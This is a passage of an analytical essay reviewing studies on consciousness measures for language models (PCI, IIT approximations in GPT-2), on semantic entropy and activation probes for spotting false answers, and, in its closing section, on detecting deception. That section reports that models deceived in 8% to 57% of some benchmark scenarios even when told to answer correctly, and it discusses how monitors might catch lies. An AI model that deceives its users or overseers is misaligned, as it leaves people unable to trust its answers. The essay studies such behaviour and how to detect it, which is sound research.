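To compute the index, researchers hold a coil against the head and send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 times or more and average the recordings, which removes most activity unrelated to the pulse. They estimate where in the cortex the response arose and build a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if activity at that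 place and moment was statistically significant, and 0 otherwise. Then they compress the table.

The compression step computes Lempel-Ziv complexity. It reads a sequence from left to right, ends each piece as soon as it no longer matches anything earlier in the sequence, and counts the pieces. The sequence 0101010101010101 has three pieces: 0, 1, and the rest, which only repeats the beginning. The sequence 0001101001000101 is the same length but has six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. A table with few ones is easy to compress however they are arranged, so the last step divides the result by the entropy of the ones and zeros. This entropy is 1 bit if half the entries are ones and 0.47 bits if a tenth are.

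One healthy person had an index of 0.51 while awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief response near the coil, and the index was 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep set off activity across much of the brain, but the activity was so uniform that the index was only 0.23.

The pulse also deals with a problem that text metrics have. Electrical noise or muscle activity could make an ordinary brain recording look complex, just as random word lists score as complex under gzip. A recording of two unconnected brain areas could also look complex. PCI counts only activity that the pulse caused, and the pulse can affect distant areas only through the brain's connections.

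### Calibration on people who could report

Casali and colleagues analyzed 208 recording sessions from 52 people. The scores of people known to be conscious did not overlap with those of people known to be unconscious.

| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep or general anesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Light sedation with propofol (6 people) | 0.34–0.42 |
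| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

The two locked-in patients were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down. They produced almost no language, yet they scored as high as healthy people.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set the threshold in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, using a benchmark group of 150 healthy or brain-injured people who could report whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers then applied it to patients who could not communicate. Of these, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state scored above it.

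The benchmark group included people who were conscious but cut off from their surroundings, such as dreamers. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared three drugs that make people unresponsive. PCI was low under propofol and xenon, and people reported no experience afterwards. Under ketamine, PCI was high and people reported vivid dreams. PCI therefore tracks reported experience rather than responsiveness, which is discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

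The perfect result on the benchmark group overstates the accuracy somewhat, since the researchers chose the threshold using the same people. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) tested the same threshold on new patients in Moscow, with analysts who did not know the diagnoses. It identified 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients (92%), but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 62% to almost 100%. Four of 11 vegetative patients also scored above the threshold. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Six months later, one had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and there was no information on the fourth.

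None of this supports compressing what someone says as a measure of integration. A healthy person who repeats one word for an hour produces a very regular text, but there is no reason to expect that person's PCI to be low.

A closer analogue for a language model would be to disturb some of its activations, record how the disturbance spreads, and compress the record. That is easy to do, but the threshold of 0.31 comes from the brains of people who could report their experience, and no language model is known to be conscious or unconscious in the way those people were. The score could also be high for a feed-forward network, even though its φ is zero, because a disturbance in an early layer can spread through the later layers in a complicated pattern that compresses poorly.

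### Removing an attention head from GPT-2

Calculating φ directly is infeasible for a language model, so researchers rely on substitutes. Shardlow and Przybyła (2024) note in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* that the running time of the available software grows as n⁵ × 3ⁿ, where n is the number of units. If five units took one second, fifty would take about 3 × 10²⁶ seconds, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

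In *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025) disabled one attention head in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 and compared the model's own perplexity on five short sentences before and after. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and this model has 144 of them.

| Subject of the sentence | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
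|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke patient | 88.18 | 84.81 | −3.8% |
| AI in medicine | 90.02 | 84.32 | −6.3% |
| A woman opening a door | 28.41 | 27.57 | −3.0% |
| Neural networks | 31.15 | 32.02 | +2.8% |
| Perplexity | 136.93 | 148.22 | +8.2% |

Shin and colleagues reasoned that a system that keeps working after losing a part is not a unified whole. They concluded that GPT-2's φ is negligible and that current language models are not conscious.

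One head and five sentences are very little evidence. The interpretation is also inconsistent, because it treats the 8.2% rise as a causal contribution but the 6.3% fall as a sign of redundancy. The head affected the output in both cases, and φ doesn't depend on whether the effect helps the model predict a sentence.

A larger experiment of the same kind would not solve the main problem. A program could consist of two modules that never exchange signals, one that reads and predicts only the odd-numbered tokens of a text and one that does the same for the even-numbered tokens. If each module gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, every token has a surprisal of 1 bit and the perplexity is 2. Removing one module and having the program guess among 32 equally likely words on that module's turns raises the surprisal of half the tokens to 5 bits, so the average rises to 3 bits and the perplexity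 to 8.

No signals pass between the two modules, so cutting between them leaves the perplexity at 2, and φ for the pair is zero. But removing either module quadruples the perplexity, so the program looks highly integrated by this measure.

The opposite error is also possible when two modules constantly influence each other but each can predict the text well enough alone. Removing one would then barely change the perplexity, although cutting the connection between them would change how both modules' states develop.

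The measure fails because it is based on removing a part, whereas the cut that defines φ leaves both parts running. A more faithful experiment would replace only the signals between the two parts with noise and record the effect on the model's internal states. It would also have to find the least damaging cut among the roughly 10⁴³ ways to divide 144 heads into two groups.

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity reflects prediction and not necessarily irreducibility, and that a component can affect the output without being structurally indispensable. Their case against consciousness in GPT-2 is stronger when based on its architecture, since a feed-forward network has a φ of zero however its perplexity changes.

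### Treating a sequence of tokens as the system

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, used a simplified formula for φ that does compare the whole with its parts:

φ̂ = I(whole now; whole next) − I(part 1 now; part 1 next) − I(part 2 now; part 2 next)

Here I is mutual information, and the division into parts is the one that loses the least information. The formula correctly gives zero for the two separate modules. If each module's state carries 3 bits about its own next state, the whole carries 6 bits, and 6 − 3 − 3 = 0.

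Miyanishi and Mitani connect the formula to perplexity by arguing, incorrectly, that the information in the parts must be negligible when φ̂ is large. If that were true, φ̂ would roughly equal its first term, which can be written as an entropy minus a log-perplexity, so a lower perplexity should go with a higher φ̂. But if the whole carries 10 bits and the parts carry 7 in total, φ̂ is 3 bits, while the first term is 10. For the two separate modules, the first term is 6 bits, but φ̂ is zero.

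They also trained the medium-sized GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with an objective that combined perplexity and φ̂, and found that the two were highly correlated during training. This is weak evidence of a deeper connection, because the training adjusted both at once.

The estimates of φ̂ were negative, although the φ of IIT never is. Miyanishi and Mitani attribute the negative values to GPT-2's limited capacity. Another possible reason is redundancy between the parts. If both parts carry the same 3 bits, the whole also carries only 3, and the formula gives 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

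A transformer has no recurrent connections, so Miyanishi and Mitani used the growing sequence of sampled tokens as the system's changing state. They call the result "superficial" because those tokens leave the network and return as input. They hypothesize that a future superintelligence could have the statistics of a conscious system without being conscious, and they don't claim that a high integration value would make a model conscious.

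Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) used a related score as a training reward in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*. They took the model's vectors for the tokens of an answer, adjusted them for the prompt, and reduced each to four or five numbers. Numbers above the average became 1 and the others 0. Each token thus became a state of four or five on-off units, and each pair of neighboring tokens became a transition between states. They used the frequencies of these transitions to build a table of probabilities.

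For every token, the researchers calculated what IIT calls intrinsic information. For the effect of a state, it is

p × log(p/q)

where p is the probability of a particular next state given the current one, and q is the average probability of that next state over all possible current states. With five units there are 32 states. If the current state always leads to the same next state, and q is 1/32, the value is 1 × log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If it leads there only half the time, the value is 0.5 × log₂ 16 = 2 bits. A similar calculation looks backward to the preceding state, and the researchers add the two. The score therefore rewards orderly sequences in which each state has one successor and one predecessor.

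Akbari and colleagues recognize that the score they use doesn't measure integration. They chose it because it covers only IIT's requirement of cause-effect power and leaves out irreducibility, which takes a lot of computation. For example, two unconnected modules of two units each could both cycle through their four states in a fixed order. Together they have 16 states, each with exactly one successor, so the effect part of the score is 4 bits, the maximum for four units, even though the combined system has zero φ because the modules are unconnected.

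The researchers also tried φ itself as a reward, but could compute it for only three units, and the results were less useful. For both rewards, the transition table records which states followed one another in the model's answers, but IIT requires knowing what would follow if someone set the system to each possible state. A language model's next token depends on all the preceding text, so the same five-digit state can lead to different successors depending on earlier text that the table doesn't record.

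The reward had some success at shortening answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a seven-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 5,753 to 3,988 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 17% to 23%. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy to 40%, but the answers were much longer. Rewarding predictable transitions also lowered the entropy of the output, as one would expect. Akbari and colleagues state that such features do not imply that the model is conscious, although elsewhere in the paper they call the score a measure of "token-level consciousness".

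The method of turning token vectors into on-off units comes from Jingkai Li's 2025 study, *Can Consciousness Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* Li applied IIT to representations from Theory of Mind tests, which consist of questions about what other people believe or intend. A typical question is where someone will look for an object moved while they were out of the room. If estimates of φ differed between correct and wrong answers, that could help explain how a model handles such questions. But such a difference would be evidence of integration only if the reduced units preserved the network's causal structure, and the conversion does not ensure that they do. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the results of applying IIT to language models as negative or inconclusive.

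### Patterns of activity over time

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) recorded 128 activation values from the medium-sized GPT-2 at each of 256 generated tokens. They did not try to estimate φ, but combined two measures from brain research into an index. One is the Hurst exponent, which shows whether fluctuations tend to persist over time, and the other is how much the synchronization between the recorded values varies. The Hurst exponent contributes most to the index when it is 0.7, a value typical of the waking brain.

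The index averaged 0.41 when the model answered reasoning prompts, −0.19 when it answered the same prompts at a temperature of 2.5, and −0.58 when it had to repeat a word or phrase. Removing attention heads or adding noise to the weights gave values in between. With 15 runs per condition, only the difference between reasoning and high-temperature sampling remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

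That comparison changes the temperature and therefore the text the model later takes as input. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they did not control for output entropy and cannot attribute the difference to reasoning. They also say the index does not measure consciousness.

The experiments with damaged models show how strongly the text can influence such an index. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Signals pass from earlier layers to later ones, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing which tokens the model produced and then read. On layers 1 and 4 alone, the model with missing heads scored higher than the intact one, at 0.44 against 0.20. If both models had read the same fixed text, their activations in all the recorded layers would have been identical.

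### Why φ belongs to the hardware

All these studies describe the network as a mathematical object, as do two of the three arguments by Shardlow and Przybyła that transformer models cannot be conscious according to IIT. Shardlow and Przybyła point out that a single pass through the network is feed-forward, and that successive passes are connected only by the word that one produces and the next reads. In LaMDA, the Google chatbot that an engineer called sentient in 2022, 8,192 numbers represent that word, while the network has 137 billion weights, about 17 million times as many. They consider this connection too weak to unite the passes, just as two people don't form a single mind by talking.

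The size of the connection between passes depends, however, on the program that runs the model. To save time, many programs store intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuse them, so each pass receives far more than one word. Other programs recompute everything from the text. Both give the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors, but they link the passes differently. So even someone who knew every weight and activation couldn't tell from them which physical parts influence one another.

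IIT avoids this ambiguity by assigning φ to physical systems. Measuring it would require identifying the physical units (in a computer, perhaps transistors), setting them to various states and seeing how they affect one another. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expect a digital computer to have a very low φ because each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that the computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it runs. Findlay and colleagues extended this argument in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), and Shardlow and Przybyła use it as their third argument.

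According to IIT, an artificial brain made of silicon could be conscious if its components were physically connected much like neurons, but the way ordinary computers are built means that one simulating the same brain would not be.

Machines with different values of φ can therefore run the same language model and produce the same text, and even the same activations. It is also unclear which machine a given text is evidence about, because companies often split one large model across several chips, and each chip may process many users' conversations at once. Someone who accepts IIT would have to examine the circuits, even with a better activation-level measure.

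### What functionalists would count as evidence

According to functionalist theories, by contrast, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on its hardware. If so, the running program is the right thing to study, and activations are relevant evidence.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace makes it available to many specialized processes, such as those for memory and perception. To test for this in a language model, a researcher would look for a set of activations that plays this role and block it to see whether the other processes lose access to the information. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to build such a workspace around existing language models by scheduling how their components exchange information. Text passed between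 those components could be part of the mechanism, but a researcher would still need to trace where the text goes and what it changes, which can't be determined from its compression ratio.

Recurrent processing theory requires feedback within neural circuits, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. Chen and colleagues see a parallel to this feedback in programs that have a model criticize and revise its own answers. Such a loop through written text might qualify if feedback matters because it lets later processing correct earlier processing, but it probably doesn't if what matters is sustained interaction between parts of a circuit.

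*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no agreed measure of consciousness for language models because the theories disagree. Researchers instead check a model's architecture against lists of indicator properties derived from several theories. *Measuring the Machine* mentions a 14-point checklist whose developers concluded that no model at the time was conscious.

A model's reports can also be stronger evidence of experience under functionalism than under IIT, if researchers can check them against the model's internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that its results could be evidence of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. It adds that they do not directly address phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A functionalist who thinks experience consists in this kind of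 access could take the results as evidence of experience. A proponent of IIT would not, because the chips running the model have the same causal structure whether or not its reports are accurate.

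## Experiments on entropy, knowledge and false answers

Knowledge is easier to study than integration because researchers can ask a model a factual question and check the answer. A model that has learned a fact should put most of its probability on one answer, while a model that is guessing should spread it over several, which means higher entropy. If so, entropy could help people spot likely false answers even when they don't know the right ones.

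### Wording and meaning

Entropy over tokens is a poor way to test this idea, because it also rises when a model could phrase the same answer in several ways. Suppose someone asks a model which ocean the Java Trench is part of. "The Indian Ocean" and "It's in the Indian Ocean" are different token sequences with the same meaning. If S is the answer as written and M is its meaning, the entropy of S has two parts:

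H(S) = H(M) + H(S | M)

The first part is uncertainty about what to answer, and the second is uncertainty about how to word it. A model that puts all its probability on one ocean but has ten equally likely phrasings has an entropy of 0 + ln 10 = 2.30 nats. A model that gives three oceans probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with four equally likely phrasings for each, has 0.90 + ln 4 = 2.28 nats. The totals are almost equal, although only the second model divides its probability among different answers.

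Semantic entropy estimates H(M) alone. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They used a second language model to group answers that implied each other in the context of the question. They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computed the entropy over the groups. When a model's probabilities are not available, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead and works about as well.

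If six of the ten answers name the Indian Ocean, three the Pacific and one the Southern Ocean, the discrete version gives

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers that all name the Indian Ocean have a semantic entropy of 0, however they are worded. Ten answers that all name the Pacific, which is wrong, also score 0, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

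The grouping can also fail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The judging model put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers agreed. Ten samples can also miss variation in the answers. A model that gives a different answer 26% of the time will still produce ten matching answers in one case out of 20. Someone who has only a single finished answer can't compute semantic entropy, because it requires repeated runs of the same prompt.

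### The original results and later comparisons

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the reference passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few errors when given the passages. Then they checked how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones.

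| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the final activations | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning thus raised the chance that a wrong answer scored above a right one from 69% to 79%. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors that change with the random seed, which is a narrower aim than its later reputation suggests. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They excluded misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward, all of which can produce the same wrong answer every time.

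Later scores for semantic entropy vary a good deal. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on three question sets and found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.79. They also had a judging model rate how doubtful the answers sounded. For Qwen2.5 on one question set, this rating predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76, while semantic entropy was close to chance at 0.53. Ji and colleagues also point out that a model that consistently declines to answer has low semantic entropy. Ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so their entropy is low even though they suggest that the model doesn't know the answer.

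The broadest comparison, Wang and Zhang's (2026) *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that use only a model's outputs, across four models and four dataset settings. No method was best everywhere, though methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each model's greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can do worse than guessing (an AUROC below 0.5) because it rates a right answer that varies a little as more likely to be wrong than a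 wrong answer that never varies.

Part of this failure follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that the model repeats consistently, and consistent answers have low semantic entropy. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues in larger models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors.

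In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two models on a Chinese and an English question set. When all of a model's sampled answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 14% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

If a model's training text contained a common misconception, a self-consistent error could still reflect what the model has learned. Low entropy would then indicate a firm but false belief, or whatever plays that role in a language model. The link between entropy and knowledge is weaker if a model has learned the right answer but still gives a wrong one with high certainty.

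### Certain and wrong despite knowing better

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these cases. To test whether a model knew a fact, they showed it three example questions with answers, asked it a question about the fact, and collected one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if all six answers matched the reference exactly. They then put a harmless preamble before the same question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the greedy answer was now wrong.

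They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy over ten samples. An answer counted as certain if it passed the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could correctly answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but after the child's preamble it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy near zero.

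These cases were not just noise in the certainty scores. Simhi and colleagues compared the child's preamble with one about two students taking a test. Of the trivia questions that Mistral 7B got wrong with high certainty under at least one preamble, 28% produced such errors under both. The overlap was 5% for random samples of the same size drawn from the model's errors.

The cases also persisted when Simhi and colleagues changed the temperature used to compute semantic entropy. As expected, even more of the errors counted as certain at 0.5 than at 1. The comparison covers only two temperatures, but 1 is the harder test, and the measure based on the first token's probability involves no sampling.

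A follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts false answers by both knowledge and certainty.

| | Model is certain | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| It doesn't know the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The three base models in this study gave six right answers out of six on about two thirds of the trivia questions and one third of the questions from Google searches. They gave no right answers on nearly all the others. With a preamble, they answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrongly, and were certain of 9% to 43% of these wrong answers. Multiplying the two rates for Mistral 7B gives a rough estimate of how often it was both wrong and certain, which is about 0.6% of the trivia questions it knew when semantic entropy measured certainty, and about 3.6% of the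 search questions it knew when token probability did.

Ordinary instructions to be accurate produced almost as many errors as the preambles, even though the preambles may have invited mistakes. In the one about the students, the weaker student answers and needs only half marks, so a wrong answer could be good role-play. But Mistral, which had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, named the Pacific when a prompt asked for replies grounded in facts and precision. These experiments don't show an intention to mislead, which would need a different kind of test to detect.

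The main dispute is whether six right answers show that a model knows a fact. To check this, Simhi and colleagues computed the difference between the model's average activations for right and wrong answers, and added a multiple of it at 48 attention heads while the model answered. This can help only if the network already contains the fact. The intervention corrected 13% to 21% of the wrong answers to known questions and 5% to 7% of those to unknown ones. The higher rate for known questions supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

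The answer key is a weaker point, because at least two of the six example high-certainty errors printed in the first study are defensible answers. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker did play the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*. Such cases inflate the error rates, but they probably don't account for most of the errors, because a manual check of 40 supposed errors in the follow-up found only one that the exact-match rule had marked too strictly.

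### Varying errors and raw logits

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that these counterexamples lie outside its intended use. Farquhar and colleagues had already excluded consistent errors from the method's scope, and Tan and colleagues confirmed that it works well on errors that vary between samples. The method also needs no labeled examples of false answers. A clinic that uses a chatbot could reasonably send answers with high semantic entropy to a doctor for review, but the counterexamples are a reason not to skip the review when the entropy is low.

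Ma and colleagues tried to distinguish between answers that semantic entropy scores as equally safe. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, although Ma and colleagues suggest that this level carries information about how much relevant training the model has had. Their method, Semantic Energy, samples and groups answers in the same way, but scores a group C as

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ z̄ᵢ

where n is the total number of samples, z̄ᵢ is the average logit of the tokens in answer i, and the sum runs over the answers in the group. A lower value means a more reliable answer. If a model gives five matching answers to each of two questions, with average logits of 20 and 15, the semantic entropy is 0 for both. The energies are −20 and −15, so the second answer counts as riskier.

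Across the two models and two question sets, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. On questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy always scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while Semantic Energy reached 0.59–0.67. That still leaves many confident errors undetected.

The theory behind it is also weak. Adding 10 to every logit would lower the energy by 10 and leave the probabilities, the text and the training loss unchanged. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies, and attribute their energy-like behavior to side effects of how developers initialize and regularize networks. A cut-off that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

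### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Simhi and colleagues inferred knowledge from correct answers, so they could not detect facts that a model has stored but never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge in a way that also covers these facts. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one. A model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. The score can be external, computed from the model's token probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

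One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking the candidates by probability put only three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. Asking the model whether each candidate was correct and ranking by the probability of "True" raised that to five. A linear probe on the activations ordered all eight pairs correctly, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples from the model.

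The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and added the right answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have memorized these answers. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

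In those cases the right answer never appears among the sampled answers, so semantic entropy cannot detect it. The result also weakens one half of the classification in *HACK*, since six wrong answers out of six don't prove that a model lacks the fact.

There are reasons to interpret the gap cautiously. Ranking the right answer first when a researcher supplies it resembles recognition more than recall. Using the probe to choose among each model's own 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. The logits are a linear function of the final activations and can preserve much of the information in them, so a classifier trained on all the logits might close part of the gap.

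### Probes for invented names and facts

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes to find invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, used web search to label each name, date and citation in the training texts as supported or not. A linear probe learned to estimate from each token's activations whether it belonged to an invented item. A stronger version also trained adapters, which are small additions to the network. The table gives AUROCs for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in that order.

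| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

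The linear probe clearly performs best on long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller model, ordinary token entropy does better, probably because short answers can't vary much in wording. The results with adapters are harder to interpret because the adapters change the activations that the probe uses, so some of the improvement may come from what the network learned during adapter training.

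Farquhar and colleagues had found the reverse, with semantic entropy clearly outperforming a classifier trained on activations. But they trained their classifier on only 400 examples per question set, and it did worse on kinds of questions it had not seen. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labeled texts. A probe's advantage over entropy therefore depends partly on how much labeled data it is trained on, while entropy needs none.

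A successful probe also doesn't show that the model knew it was inventing something. Obeso and colleagues ran the probes (with adapters) on the activations of models reading text that other models had written. The AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each model read its own text. The reading model has no access to the writing model's activations, so most of the signal must come from the text combined with the reading model's knowledge of the world.

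Errors in the labels limit the precision one can expect. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 items. In a test with planted errors, the labeling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use, because at a false alarm rate of 10% the best ones find only about 70% of the invented items in long texts.

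Self-consistent errors are hard for probes to detect too. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, probes trained and tested on the same question set had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Adding a probe on the activations of a second model that read the same answers raised the range for self-consistent errors to 0.81 to 0.93. Different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent.

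Probes and second models can thus distinguish a question on which all of a model's sampled answers agree and are right from one on which they all agree and are wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for both questions because it measures disagreement among the sampled answers.

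## Experiments on detecting deception

A false answer that a model gives with certainty may be an honest error. To study lies, researchers need cases where they have reason to think the model could have answered correctly. In principle, lying could raise or lower entropy. A question about the capital of France has one true answer and thousands of false ones, so a model that answers falsely on purpose has more options, and perhaps a higher entropy. But a model that denies having a secret may use the same sentence every time, with an entropy close to zero.

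### Entropy under instructions to lie

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) tested this directly on the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The prompts came from three benchmarks, ThoughtCrime (100 ethical dilemmas with two options each), DeceptionBench (300 scenarios in which the model has some motive to mislead) and MASK (334 prompts about known facts and disinformation). Every prompt came with one of five instructions: answer correctly, answer correctly and persuasively, state a falsehood plainly, make a falsehood look honest, or state a falsehood with the highest confidence the model could justify.

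The researchers computed the entropy of the model's own next-token distribution at each step and averaged it over the whole response, including the written reasoning before the answer. The table shows how much each instruction changed this average on ThoughtCrime, compared with the plain instruction to answer correctly. Under the plain instruction, the average was 1.11 nats for Qwen, 0.76 for GPT-OSS and 0.82 for GLM.

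| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and persuasive | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Plain falsehood | −0.14 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Honest-looking falsehood | −0.06 | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Falsehood with maximum confidence | −0.07 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

Instructions to lie lowered Qwen's entropy and raised that of the other two models. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose for Qwen and fell for the other two, by at most 0.07. Someone who learned from GPT-OSS to treat high entropy as a sign of lying would therefore find Qwen's honest answers more suspicious than its lies.

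GPT-OSS's entropy rose under every instruction to lie on all three benchmarks. But on ThoughtCrime its average response also grew from 485 tokens to between 665 and 817, probably because choosing a falsehood took extra reasoning. Longer and different reasoning can raise the average entropy even if the answers are no less certain.

In practice, a monitor has to separate deceptive from honest responses to the same instruction, which is also harder than comparing instructions. DeceptionBench and MASK allow this test because their scenarios led the models to deceive in 8% to 57% of cases even when the instruction asked for a correct answer. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labeled the deceptive responses using the question, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

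### Asking the model what it believes

Asad and colleagues also had the models rate each of their answers on two ten-step scales, one for belief (how likely the answer was to be factually correct) and one for commitment (how firmly the model could defend it). They then showed the model its answer in a fresh conversation and recorded the probability it gave to the verdict "True". The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting deceptive responses when no instruction asked for a falsehood.

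| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Low stated commitment | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Low probability of "True" | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Low average token probability | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

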